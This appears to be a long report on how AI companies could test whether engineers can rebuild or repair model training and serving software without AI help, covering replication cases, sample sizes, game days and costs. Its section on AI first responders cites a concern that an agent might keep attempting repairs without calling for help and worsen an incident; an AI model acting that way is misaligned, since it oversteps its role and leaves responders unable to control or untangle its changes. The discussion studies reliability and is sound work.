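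Hugging Face generated the training data by running R1, so it had a working copy of the reference system, which a rebuild team wouldn't have in an outage. Copying a model's answers is also much easier than reproducing the reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason.

### Companies that started again

When Yi Tay left Google for the start-up Reka, he lost the tools he was used to. In Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, the interviewer introduces Tay as a former co-lead on the architecture of Google's PaLM 2 model. In a 2024 essay, Tay described rented clusters that ranged from passable to unusable, with some failing every few hours, and public training code that was well below Google's standard. Reka still trained strong models with 7 billion and 21 billion parameters. Tay's knowledge of model design carried over, but his knowledge of Google's infrastructure was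 much less useful outside the company.

Meta's rebuild was far larger, and its scope is unclear. *Meta's Introducing Muse Spark (2026)* describes how the company "rebuilt our pretraining stack" over nine months, changing the model's architecture, training method and data. Elsewhere the company used a broader phrase, "our AI stack from the ground up", which Social Media Today quotes. *The Next Web's Meta's Muse Spark is here (2026)* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also mentioned new infrastructure. The phrase "from the ground up" doesn't establish that people rewrote every layer, because a company can replace its data pipeline and training method but keep its chips, drivers, storage and most of its libraries.

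Meta also had extraordinary resources. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Wang's company, Scale AI, and offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta did the work in 2025 and 2026, when AI help was hard to avoid.

Meta aimed to beat its old stack, so nobody can say when the new one first matched it. By Meta's own measurements on a series of small models, the new recipe matches the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power. Meta delayed Muse Spark because it had done worse than rivals in internal tests, and it came fourth on an industry index at its release. The new stack may have matched the old one months earlier, in which case nine months is too high an estimate for a plain rebuild.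 But a company without Meta's money and staff might need longer.

Fortune (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.1 followed three months later. Updating a model is usually less work than making a new one, but the short gap also fits the idea that most of the effort goes into the stack and that later models are quicker to build.

Elon Musk also talked in 2026 about rebuilding xAI from its foundations. The remark didn't include a team size, starting point or finishing date, so it can't be compared with the other cases.

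### An estimate of five to ten people

In OpenAI's April 2025 talk about GPT-4.5, one of its engineers estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, which had originally taken hundreds. The estimate was untested, and those people would have used the newer and better stack that OpenAI had just finished building, which the organisers of a rebuild test take away.

The estimate may even be a reason for pessimism about rebuilding. If ten people with the stack can do what once took hundreds without it, much of the original effort probably went into the software and knowledge that the ten now rely on. But some of the hundreds would have worked on things a rebuild could skip, such as failed experiments, so the ratio doesn't show how many people a rebuild needs.

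### The cases compared

| Project | People | Starting point | Chips | Time | Result | AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Meta researchers, with a lead from OpenAI | GPT-3's paper and public software | 992 GPUs | About two months for the final run | Close to GPT-3, but weaker with examples in the prompt | Little or none |
| Olmo 3 32B | More than 60 contributors | OLMo 2's software and settings | 1,024 GPUs | 56 days, without the research | Close to the best open-weight models of its size | Probable |
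| Marin 32B | One full-time engineer and advisers | A smaller model's recipe and Marin's own software | Google TPUs | About a summer | Better on average than OLMo 2 32B | Probable |
| Apertus 70B | 17 core members and about 70 others | NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software | Up to 4,096 GPUs | Several months | Strong for an open model, especially in many languages | Probable |
| nanochat | One expert | PyTorch and earlier teaching projects | Eight GPUs | Four hours to train; writing time unclear | A small working chatbot | Code completion |
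| Open-R1 | Hugging Face staff and volunteers | A paper, R1's weights and its answers | A GPU cluster | About four months for the first stage | Matched a small model trained on R1's answers | Probable |
| Reka | Researchers with experience at large companies | Public software | Rented GPUs | Unclear | Strong models of 7 and 21 billion parameters | Possible |
| Muse Spark | A large, very well-paid team | Meta's staff, data and computing power | Meta's clusters | Nine months | Fourth on an industry index | Almost certain |

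The times in the column can't be sensibly averaged because they measure different things. Olmo 3's time starts when the code and recipe are ready, while Meta's includes developing them.

### Why successes are over-represented

All eight projects produced something worth publishing, which is partly why their records exist. Suppose 20 groups try to replicate a model, and 12 succeed. If ten of the successful groups publish but only one of the others does, readers will see ten successes in 11 attempts, or 91%, when the true rate is 60%. In rebuild-test terms, the published record leaves out nearly all the censored runs. Marin also publishes its failed experiments, but the project as a whole succeeded. Raff recorded both successful and unsuccessful attempts to reproduce papers, and more than a third of them failed.

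Knowing that a goal is reachable also makes the work easier. Meta's engineers could keep going after dozens of restarts because GPT-3 had shown that a model of that size could be trained. GPT-3's developers didn't know that when they started. A rebuild team also knows that the original worked, so this advantage is less of a concern when replications are used as evidence for a rebuild test. But replications are a poor guide to how long a new kind of system would take.

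The use of public software is a bigger problem for this evidence. The Apertus team started with Megatron-LM, which already contains a training loop and the code for dividing a large model among thousands of GPUs. Together, these would make up most of the training half of the answer in the example test. The large projects are weak evidence that engineers can write a training loop, because their teams mostly modified and ran existing ones.

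AI help probably biases the newer cases too, by an unknown amount. A coding agent might have saved Marin's engineer weeks, or only helped with small scripts. Public software has also improved since 2021, so comparing OPT-175B with Marin can't separate the effect of AI help from that of better public software.

Some differences would tend to make a company's rebuild faster than these projects. Most of their teams were trying to improve on earlier models, and Marin's engineer had other work. A company would also have internal documents that outsiders lack.

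### Limits on time and staffing

The firmest limit from these cases is on machine time. Training Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, even though the team already had working code. Extra engineers could have saved only a few of the days lost to crashes. A company that lost both the weights and the stack for such a model would also need time to rebuild the software. More or faster chips would shorten the training, but a leading company's largest models would need far more computing power than Olmo 3. The company therefore has good reason to keep several secure copies of its weights, so that it could restore service without retraining.

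OPT-175B also shows that a good team can nearly match a known model with public software, hardly any AI help, and about three months of access to a large cluster. Marin shows that one engineer can keep a large run going on a mature stack. Neither result sets an upper limit on the time or staff an ordinary team would need, because an unknown number of similar attempts may have failed.

Open replications and company rebuilds give almost no bound on how long it would take to rebuild a production serving engine. Most of these projects were about training, and although nanochat can answer questions, it doesn't have to serve thousands of people at once. The projects also don't show how well today's engineers would work without AI help. The people who trained OPT-175B wrote and debugged code by hand every working day, whereas some engineers at AI companies now mostly direct agents.

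## Choosing the teams and how many to test

To find out how its own engineers would manage without AI, a company has to test some of them. It can choose employees who work on the component (insiders), employees who don't (newcomers), or outside engineers. These groups could get very different results on the same task.

### Insiders, newcomers and outside engineers

A test of insiders measures what the current staff still know. When the result is wrong, it is usually a false pass. For example, four people who built the serving engine may be able to rebuild most of it from memory even if the specification is useless. The company could then conclude that it is safe when its ability to rebuild depends on those four people staying.

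A test of newcomers measures whether a competent engineer who has never seen the component can learn it from the documents. When the result is misleading, it typically makes the documents look worse than they are, because newcomers may spend much of the 30 days learning the company's tools and conventions.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR asked outside contractors to fix problems in one of its own code repositories and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained the code. On the four problems for which it had times from both groups, the contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The contractors often didn't know the tools that the code relied on.

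These ratios probably wouldn't hold for a month's work. The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer on all four problems, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the code. (The gap would have been larger on one problem if the contractor had kept going, since that fix scored only 0.25 out of 1.) A serving engine takes much longer to learn. If insiders could rebuild it in 20 days and newcomers needed two extra weeks to learn the code, the newcomers would take 34 days and fail.

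A test of outside engineers measures whether the wider profession could do the job, which matters if a company might lose many of its staff at once. It typically gives a false result when a team passes only because the recruits were unusually good. A developer of vLLM might find the example test easy, but the company couldn't count on hiring four such people during an industry-wide AI outage, when its competitors would want them too.

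### People who never understood the system, and people who understood an older one

Insiders may not understand their own company's system. *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) describes two ways a company can end up with software that none of its maintainers can explain. In "non-construction", people never form a working picture of the system because AI writes their changes from the start. In "divergence", people have an accurate picture of an older version, but AI has changed the code since.

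Ginac illustrates divergence with an invented engineer who built the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Over six months she approves a series of AI-written changes to it, all of which pass their tests. When customers start getting charged twice, she first looks at the check she designed to prevent this and finds it working correctly. One of the changes gives every retry a new identifying key, so her check treats it as a new payment.

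If Ginac is right, some insiders will do no better than newcomers. An engineer who joined the serving team this year and has always worked through agents may have no mental picture of how the engine works. Long experience elsewhere wouldn't make up for this, since Ginac puts a twenty-year veteran who joined last month in the same group. Newcomers should be about equally slow on old and new features, because both are unfamiliar. They may also get less help than newcomers used to, because the colleagues who would teach them have out-of-date knowledge too.

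Insiders whose knowledge of the stack is outdated should do well on features they wrote by hand and worse on those that AI changed later. Someone who wrote the request scheduler in 2024 might quickly rebuild that version but leave out a rule for cancelled requests that an agent added in 2026. A newcomer might do better on that rule because they have no old design to rely on and more reason to read the specification closely.

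To look for this pattern, organisers could use the change history to label each hidden test as old or new, then compare scores on the two groups. Ginac proposes a similar comparison, in which the same person diagnoses faults without AI in code they worked out themselves and in code that changed without them. If a reminder to check carefully closes the gap, the problem was inattention.

Divergence probably does less harm in a rebuild than in a repair. The payment engineer had to find out what had changed, whereas a rebuild team can go back to the old design if that design meets the criteria.

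This is only a framework, and nobody has run the study Ginac proposes. Shen and Tamkin's experiments on learning with AI provide some support for non-construction. For divergence, Ginac can cite only the trial by Becker and colleagues, which didn't measure how well developers understood their code.

### The same job in different hands

Even teams with similar skills can produce very different results. In *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009) had four companies separately build the same small web application for keeping track of a Norwegian laboratory's studies, from an 11-page specification. Each team had two developers and a project manager, and the researchers checked their CVs to make sure they had about three years' experience.

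The most expensive company charged 6.4 times as much as the cheapest. The researchers chose the four companies from 35 bidders partly for their spread of prices, so four random bidders would probably have differed less. The cheapest company also used 155 hours of the client's time, compared with 85 to 108 for the others. Adding the client's time at €60 an hour reduces the ratio to 3.4.

Calendar time varied much less, from 65 days for the fastest team to more than 80 for the two slowest, and all four finished late. Quality varied a lot. A defect score weighted by severity ranged from 10 to 31, and Anda and colleagues rated two of the systems good for maintainability and two poor. Higher pay didn't reliably buy better software, since one of the two better-paid companies delivered an overcomplicated system that was hard to maintain. A company that compared rebuild teams only by how long they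 took could therefore miss most of the difference between them.

Prechelt's *Plat_Forms* describes a contest in January 2007 in which nine teams of three professional developers had 30 hours to build the same community website. Three teams used Java, three used Perl and three used PHP. All nine delivered something that worked, but none met all 127 functional requirements. The most complete site had more than three times as many working features as the least complete, and both were written in Java. One of the weakest teams spent almost a day setting up its server, and another chose an unfinished framework.

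Both studies predate AI coding tools, so these differences arose among people working without AI help. The contestants were volunteers who had worked with their teammates before, so teams drawn at random might vary even more. If a company tests only one team, a broken server could determine the result.

### What three passes show

Suppose three teams take the example test and all of them pass. If p is the share of the company's possible teams that would pass, the usual 95% lower bound is the value of p at which n random teams would have a 5% chance of all passing (pⁿ = 0.05):

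p = 0.05^(1/n).

If three teams are tested and all pass, the company can be 95% confident only that more than about 37% of its teams would pass. To show with the same confidence that at least 90% would pass, it needs 29 teams to pass without a failure.

| Passes without a failure | Lower bound on the true pass rate | Engineers | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4 | 120 |
| 3 | 37% | 12 | 360 |
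| 5 | 55% | 20 | 600 |
| 10 | 74% | 40 | 1,200 |
| 29 | 90% | 116 | 3,480 |

Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3/n, but only for samples above 30. With three rebuild teams, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 100%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes a formula that works at any level of confidence. A company that accepts 80% confidence could replace 0.05 with 0.2, and three passes would then give a lower bound of 58% on the pass rate.

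Even a company where 95% of teams would pass has only a 23% chance of getting 29 passes in a row. Allowing one failure would raise the number of teams needed to 46.

The calculation also assumes that teams succeed or fail independently. Anda and colleagues cite an experiment in which 27 students each wrote the same small program. Several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the mistakes were independent, and in several cases the students had made the same logical error. Rebuild teams share a specification, so one sentence missing from it could make them all fail. A helpful detail in the training logs could also let them all pass, and the company would then learn less about its engineers than the table implies.

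### When 29 teams are too many

Very few companies could spare 116 engineers for a month. A company that can run three full tests should normally use the same kind of team in all three. If it used one insider team, one newcomer team and one outside team, it could easily read too much into the differences between their results. Even if insiders and newcomers both had a 50% pass rate, there would be a 50% chance that one of the two teams passed and the other failed.

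A few full tests are still useful for finding out what goes wrong, such as a missing document or a tool that nobody can configure. To estimate a pass rate, the company could use smaller tasks. For example, 29 pairs of engineers could each spend three days rebuilding a cache manager. This would take 174 person-days, less than two full tests, but the result would apply only to cache managers.

Repeating the small tasks every year would also help reveal a decline. If 26 of 29 pairs passed one year and 17 the next, luck would be an unlikely explanation, whereas a drop from three passes in three full tests to two in three could easily be luck. The company could combine its full tests over several years, and passing all nine in three years would raise the lower bound to 72%. But that assumes the pass rate stayed the same, which is doubtful if people are losing practice.

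Results from different years are hard to compare when different people take part. *The Results 2011* (Plat_Forms, 2011) reports that in the repeat of Prechelt's contest, average completeness rose for Java and fell for Perl and PHP. The 2007 contest had only three teams per language, so the change could reflect who entered as much as the technology.

### Drawing names and leaving out the expert

Many developers are reluctant to work without AI, so relying on volunteers could inflate the pass rate a lot. If volunteer teams passed 80% of the time and randomly drawn teams 50%, three volunteer teams would all pass about half the time, compared with one time in eight for three random teams.

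To estimate how the whole staff would do, the organisers should list everyone the company might call on and draw names at random. Matching teams for experience, as Anda and colleagues did, is better for comparing two starting packages because it removes some of the variation between people. The results then apply only to engineers with that level of experience.

A random draw may still include the one person everyone else depends on. Software researchers measure this dependence with the truck factor, the number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes a common way to estimate it. A program uses authorship records to identify the experts on each file, then repeatedly removes the developer who is an expert on the most files until more than half the files have no expert. Wheeler cites a study of 133 popular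 projects in which about two-thirds had a truck factor of one or two.

Authorship is now weak evidence of understanding, so the organisers may do better to ask several engineers whom they would call if the serving engine broke at night. The organisers can then leave that person out and see whether the team copes. Google's annual disaster drills also exclude key staff, experts and leaders, according to *Weathering the Unexpected*. In one drill, a simulated earthquake cut off the company's headquarters. A system for tracking approvals kept running, but everyone who could give the critical approvals or change the list of approvers was at headquarters.

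The excluded expert shouldn't be one of the two colleagues who answer the team's questions, or the test will measure how well the team can consult the expert. The team can instead log every question that nobody else can answer. The expert can write down the answers after the test, which is useful even if the team passes.

### Notice, practice and careers

Google's drills have shut down data centres and offices without notice. That would be hard to do in a 30-day test, because 12 engineers can't drop their work for a month without warning. A company could announce the dates early, draw the names a week before and keep the component secret until the first morning. Some engineers will study in case they are chosen, which makes the result a worse measure of what people normally remember but gives the company better-prepared staff.

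Practice between tests also affects what a pass shows. Anyone who rebuilt the engine last year knows much of the answer, so the organisers should leave past participants out or report their results separately. If they leave them out, three teams use up 12 people a year, and a pool of 60 would last five years. If the company trains everyone regularly, a pass shows what its engineers can do with regular practice, and they may lose that ability soon after the training stops.

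Career pressure can badly distort a test, as the US Air Force learned. In January 2014, evidence emerged that nuclear missile officers at a base in Montana had texted each other test answers. An investigation implicated 91 officers, and nine commanders lost their jobs (Washington Examiner, *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*). The pass mark was 90%, and a senior general said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass (Exchange Monitor, *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal*). They wanted perfect scores because promotions depended on them, former officers told NPR (WRVO, 2014). The Air Force secretary blamed the need for perfection for "a climate of undue stress" (Garamone, 2014, *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force*). The Air Force kept the pass mark but stopped recording individual scores (Michigan Public, 2014).

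In a rebuild test, asking an AI model on a phone would be the equivalent of texting answers. Engineers would have more reason to do it if their managers used the weighted score in promotion decisions. The organisers should therefore report results by team, without names, and keep them out of performance reviews. They should also make sure engineers don't get a worse review for spending a month away from their usual projects.

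But if nothing depends on the result, some people may give up early, as METR suspects some of its paid participants did on long tasks. A modest bonus for the whole team if it finishes would probably help, although it would also give people a small reason to cheat. A manager whose standing depends on a pass will be tempted to send the best people, so someone else should draw the names.

### Showing valuable code to outsiders

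Outside engineers pose a risk to trade secrets that employees mostly don't. The specification, weights and logs in a starting package could be valuable to a competitor, and an engineer who has worked with them for 30 days will remember some of what they contain. A confidentiality agreement would help, but it is hard to enforce when the information is in someone's memory. If an engineer from a rival company uses that company's unpublished methods in the rebuilt engine, that could also lead to a lawsuit.

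The simplest precaution is to test outsiders on a component whose main ideas are public. The design of a serving engine's cache has been in the open literature since 2023, so a specification for one needn't reveal much. The organisers can supply an open-weight model instead of the company's own, and made-up requests instead of users' conversations. A training recipe is much harder to disguise, because the settings are often the valuable part. If the organisers remove them, outsiders may fail because they lack information that the company's staff would have in a real emergency.

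Former employees are a possible compromise. They may already be bound by confidentiality agreements, and they will have seen some of the material. Having seen it makes them a poor sample of the wider profession, but they would be a realistic choice for a company that expects to call them back in a crisis.

The organisers also have to stop teams from learning one another's solutions. Anda and colleagues told each company that three others were building the same system, but not which ones. They ran all four projects at the same time, partly to keep the client from getting better at its role with each project. Rebuild teams should also start together where possible. If they take the test one after another, the colleagues who answer questions will learn where people get stuck and give later teams better answers.

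## Fault injection exercises as cheaper partial tests

A company that can't spare four engineers for a month can still learn something about their skills in an afternoon by deliberately breaking a working system and timing how long they take to find and repair the fault. Fault injection takes less time than a rebuild test because the team starts with a system that is nearly right, but it also tests less for the same reason.

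### Google's drills and Netflix's experiments

Google's site reliability engineers started its Disaster Recovery Testing programme in 2006, according to *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* explains that the drills began small, with teams writing safe tests of their own services. Some of those tests weren't very useful, but they got people to take part. Later drills took down the servers that manage the company's source code, and then a whole data centre.

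Many of the weaknesses these drills exposed were in what people did rather than in the software. When the data centre went down, some teams moved their services to their own workstations, then lost them again when the organisers disconnected headquarters. In the first test of the emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next test, more than 100 people found it, but the conference line could hold only 40. An AI developer might similarly discover that nobody on duty knows who is allowed to stop a large training run.

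Netflix developed a more experimental approach called chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) defines it as experimenting on a distributed system (one that runs across many machines) to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions. Engineers predict that some measure of normal service will hold steady during a realistic failure, then introduce the failure and try to disprove the prediction. They do this on the live system because no test copy reproduces everything about it. They also automate the experiments and repeat them, since every change to the system makes old results less reliable. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found that fewer sources covered experimenting on live systems than covered defining normal behaviour or forming a hypothesis.

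Netflix's experiments mostly test whether software can handle a failure without human help. To test what its engineers can do without AI, a company needs a game day, in which people have to respond, but it can use the same controls as Netflix.

### An experiment from hypothesis to review

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. The hypothesis is that people can still start videos when this service fails. To test this, the experiment returns an error for every bookmarks request from a small sample of users.

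In the example, the program that calls the bookmarks service runs on 180 servers. Netflix's platform creates two copies of it, each on two servers, and sends a random 1% of users to each copy. The platform makes bookmarks requests fail for only one group, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the fault.

Several rules limit the damage. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are around to help. Experiments running at the same time can together affect at most 5% of a region's traffic, and the platform stops an experiment early if it is hurting too many customers. Netflix's main monitoring data is typically five minutes old, so a separate program counts successful and failed video starts every second.

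During the experiment, engineers compare video starts, server response times and processor use between the two groups, and they repair any weakness they find. In another experiment, Netflix delayed replies from one service by about 900 milliseconds. Requests waiting for those replies tied up every worker in the calling program, which then rejected new requests. The program's timeout was far too long, so the solution was to shorten it.

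In the last step, a member of the central team checked by hand each automatically generated experiment that seemed to reveal a weakness, because false alarms would have lost the team its colleagues' trust. The checking was slow and tedious.

Passing a fault injection exercise shows only that a system can handle the kind of failure the engineers injected. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system handled them well. But the experiment did not cover what happened in a real incident, when none of the service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them.

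Netflix can also tell unusually easily whether its service is working, since a video either starts or doesn't. A serving engine can answer every request on time and still produce nonsense, so an AI developer would have to check the content of answers too, for instance by comparing the engine's token probabilities with saved ones.

### A catalogue of faults for an AI stack

The organisers of a game day can plant faults in a copy of a working training loop or serving engine. Google warns that such copies may be configured differently from the live system, which makes the results less realistic. But deliberately giving customers bad answers is hard to justify, and a training run is fairly easy to copy on a small scale, since the organisers can start from a saved checkpoint and discard the result.

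| Fault | One way to plant it | Symptom | Knowledge the repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gradient reduction | Leave one layer out when the chips average their gradients | Loss falls more slowly, and the chips' copies of that layer drift apart | Which parameters the chips must keep identical, and how they do it |
| Corrupted data shard | Replace one file of training text with random tokens | Training loss jumps while the loop reads that file | Which file each step reads, and how to turn tokens back into text |
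| Bad checkpoint | Swap one chip's part of the saved state for an older one | None until a restart, when the loss jumps | What a checkpoint contains and how the chips divide it |
| Mis-set learning rate | Multiply it by ten | Loss spikes or stops falling | Normal settings for the model, and when to go back to a checkpoint |
| Faulty sampler | Apply the temperature setting twice | Answers become repetitive, at normal speed | The order of the steps between scores and the chosen token |
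| Slow chip | Limit one chip's power | Every step takes longer, but the loss is normal | Where chips wait for one another, and how to time each one |
| Lost key-value cache | Delete stored work during heavy traffic | Load and errors rise together | How the engine stores and reuses its work on a prompt |

Some of these symptoms point to the wrong part of the system. If one of eight chips takes 50% longer to finish its calculations, the other seven have to wait for it before combining gradients. The logs show slow communication on the seven healthy chips and nothing unusual about communication on the faulty one. An engineer who doesn't know that the chips wait for one another could spend hours checking the network.

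Small changes to a fault can make it much harder to notice. If the eight chips add their gradients instead of averaging them, every gradient is eight times too large. AdamW scales its updates to recent gradients, so the loss may look almost normal, and the main clue is the gradient size in the logs. A corrupted shard is also harder to spot if the loop shuffles it evenly through the data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss on random tokens is at least about 10.8 on average. If random tokens make up 1% of the data and the normal loss is 3.0, the average rises only to about 3.08.

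The sampler fault, which applies the temperature twice, is subtle too. The sampler divides the model's scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, a temperature of 0.7 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of about 81%. Applying the temperature twice raises that to about 89%. At a temperature of 1, the fault has no effect, so a test that used only that setting would miss it.

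In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk, Palcuie of Anthropic's reliability team says that Claude's servers quite often lose their cache of stored work. They then have to process many prompts again from the beginning, which takes computing power that nobody had set aside. On a graph, requests roughly double just as errors appear, so the incident looks like a sudden rush of users.

### Taking the AI away

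An unassisted game day removes the tool that some engineers now use first. Palcuie consults Claude before checking the monitoring dashboards. On the Anthropic team that runs the system for building and testing code, Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one, according to Anthropic's *Claude on call*. The organisers therefore have to disconnect any agent that responds to alerts automatically, or it might diagnose the planted fault before the engineers start investigating.

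Ordinary alerts and dashboards can stay, but it is harder to decide whether AI-written troubleshooting guides should. One engineer on the build team worked through an incident with Claude, then had Claude write a 617-line guide from it for later investigations. Claude also keeps a log of past incidents, with their causes and fixes. Under the document ban in the example test, the team would lose both, along with much of the written record of what usually goes wrong.

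The organisers also need to hide the fault well. If it is the most recent change to the code, the team can undo that change without understanding it. This is often the right first step in an emergency, but it doesn't test understanding. The organisers could instead put the fault in a data file or a chip setting, or include it in the copy's original code so that there is no recent change to undo.

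### Detection, diagnosis and repair

Suppose the organisers slow down a chip at 10:00. An alert goes off at 10:04, the team identifies the chip at 11:30, and training is back to full speed by 11:50. Time to detection is four minutes, time to diagnosis is 86 minutes and time to repair is 20 minutes. The 110-minute total, the kind of figure averaged to get mean time to repair, would not show that diagnosis took most of that time.

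Ginac predicts that when people no longer understand a system, diagnosis takes longer but detection doesn't. Detection depends mainly on monitoring, which works equally well whether or not anyone understands the code, but diagnosis requires someone to reason from the symptom to the cause. The prediction applies only to failures in parts of the system that none of the responders understood beforehand.

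Ginac's proposed study, which nobody has run, would compare organisations with similar system complexity, monitoring quality, staff turnover, experience of past incidents and incident severity, because these factors can also affect how long diagnosis takes. The prediction would fail if heavy users of AI understood their systems as well as light users, if they understood less but diagnosed unfamiliar faults just as fast, or if those other factors explained the whole difference.

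Game days would make the study easier because the organisers know exactly when the fault began and what caused it, and they can give several teams the same fault in the same system. But Ginac suggests measuring understanding partly by asking people to diagnose planted faults. If the study also used planted faults to measure diagnosis time, it would partly be comparing a skill with itself. Asking engineers to explain a component or predict the effect of a change would be a better way to measure understanding.

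The prediction about detection is also less convincing for AI stacks than for ordinary software. No standard alert would detect a sampler that applies the temperature twice, so somebody has to notice that the answers have become repetitive. An engineer who knows the model well would probably notice sooner.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones a search has missed. Suppose a team has rebuilt the serving engine, and the organisers secretly add 20 faults to a copy of it. A second team searches the copy and finds 12 of the planted faults and six real ones that the first team left behind. It found 60% of the planted faults. If it also found 60% of the real ones, there are about ten real faults in total:

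N = r × S / s = 6 × 20 / 12 = 10.

Here r is the number of real faults found, S is the number planted, and s is the number of planted faults found. About four real faults are still in the engine.

This estimate is rough. With only 20 planted faults, a 95% interval for the true discovery rate runs from 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real faults between about 7 and 17. Even that range doesn't account for the role of chance in finding the six real faults.

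A more serious problem is that the method assumes planted and real faults are equally hard to find. People plant faults they can think of, while the real ones left after 30 days of testing are likely to be obscure, so the estimate of ten real faults is probably too low. If the second team found real faults at half the rate of planted ones, there would be 20 real faults and 14 would remain.

Two teams could instead search the same engine separately, with no planted faults. If one team finds eight real faults, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's faults. Its six are probably about half of the total, which would be 12. This estimate will also be too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy faults and their lists will overlap too much.

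### The argument over AI first responders

Engineers learn how a system fails partly by handling its routine incidents, and AI agents increasingly handle those. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that average repair times will fall but complex incidents will take much longer, because engineers will have had less practice by the time agents get stuck.

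Both could easily happen at once. Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents a year that take an hour each and five complex ones that take six hours each. The average is 75 minutes. If agents cut the routine incidents to ten minutes but the complex ones grow to 12 hours, the average falls to about 46 minutes. A manager who looked only at the average would see a big improvement.

Kalache compares engineers to airline pilots, who may never see an engine fail in flight but regularly rehearse it in simulators. But the article has no incident data to support its prediction, and Kalache works for Rootly, which sells incident-response tools and has partnered with a company that makes incident simulations. Palcuie, who doesn't sell simulators, also worries that senior engineers might lose their skills and that junior ones might never have easy incidents to learn from.

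Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond first and call a person only for something truly new. Companies set alerts conservatively because an alert can wake an engineer. Agents could investigate thousands of weaker signals, such as a 3% slowdown, before they became outages. Tane, who is building a product to do this, suggests that sceptical teams give an agent their noisiest alert for two weeks and count how often people reach a conclusion the agent missed. This would fairly test routine work, but two weeks of a familiar alert would reveal little about rare failures.

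There is good evidence that agents investigate incidents quickly. On New Year's Eve, Claude traced a burst of server errors to about 200 accounts, all sending exactly 22 images, then found that they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 apparently fraudulent accounts. Palcuie would have reported the errors as an ordinary bug. On Anthropic's build team, Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, though that analysis isn't always right.

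It is easier to show that a diagnosis was fast than that it was correct. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that investigated stalled answers from an AI model and posted a diagnosis in 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The diagnosis did not establish whether the cause was a software bug or a shortage of capacity, and the engineer on duty had to decide what to do.

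Palcuie says Claude can't fix Anthropic's incidents. Claude is "superhuman" at reading logs and collecting data but weak at telling causes from coincidences. Whenever it saw the graph of a lost cache, it concluded that traffic had grown and the company needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Written instructions could fix that mistake, but Claude would still make similar ones elsewhere. It would probably mislead a new colleague who trusted it.

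Models have improved since that talk, and opinions are changing quickly. In *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?*, a November 2026 episode of the DevOps Paradox podcast, the founder of the monitoring company OneUptime says they would now let an agent take the on-call shift but wouldn't have six months earlier.

Better agents may not remove the worst risk. Hochstein (2026), a co-author of both Netflix papers, replies to Tane in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that an agent might not call for help when it should. It could try several repairs, make the problem worse, and leave people to work out both the original fault and the effects of the agent's changes. Hochstein imagines engineers fighting agents that keep trying to intervene. Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs recommends in Salter (2026), *My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool*, that agents be allowed to read data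 during an incident but not change anything. Somarouthu's agent had read-only access to the company's cloud accounts.

A company could test Kalache's prediction on its own staff by running unassisted game days every few months. If people took longer each time to diagnose faults of similar difficulty, while the average repair time for real incidents fell, Kalache would probably be right about that company. The exercises would also give people practice, which might prevent some of the decline the exercises are meant to measure.

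### Combining repairs with a rebuild

An engineer can repair a system without being able to write it. Finding a fault that doubles the sampling temperature requires understanding the sampler, but not the scheduler or the cache manager. Because the rest of the engine works, strange behaviour is a reliable clue to the fault. On day 10 of a rebuild, dozens of bugs may be interacting, and the team can't be sure that any part is correct.

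Repair does test whether people understand the system the company runs, which a rebuild can miss. A rebuild team can design around confusing AI-written code, but a repair team has to work out what it does. Game days are therefore the better test of whether staff could handle an incident next week, and a rebuild is better for testing whether they could recover from losing the software completely.

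A company could run 30 one-day exercises for four people using the labour of one example test, not counting preparation. It could spread the faults across the stack and use the results to choose what to rebuild. If several teams failed to diagnose a lost cache, for instance, the cache manager would be a sensible choice for a short rebuild. Quick repairs would be weaker evidence that a rebuild would succeed, because nobody in the exercise had to design anything.

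The company can also run a game day on the rebuilt system after the organisers have scored it, so the exercise doesn't affect the team's time. Engineers from outside the team would repair planted faults using only the code and whatever notes the team left. This would test whether anyone but the four builders can maintain the new engine, as would asking an outside engineer to add a small feature.

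## What a test costs and whether it is worth the cost

One run of the example test would cost a company about $1.1 million, nearly all of it for people's time. That figure assumes an engineer costs $3,000 a day, or about $690,000 per 230-day working year. Some researchers at leading AI companies earn many times that, and engineers elsewhere often earn much less. The numbers of days are also assumptions, but the chip price is a market rate.

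| Cost | Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The team | 120 person-days | $360,000 |
| Starting package | 50 person-days | $150,000 |
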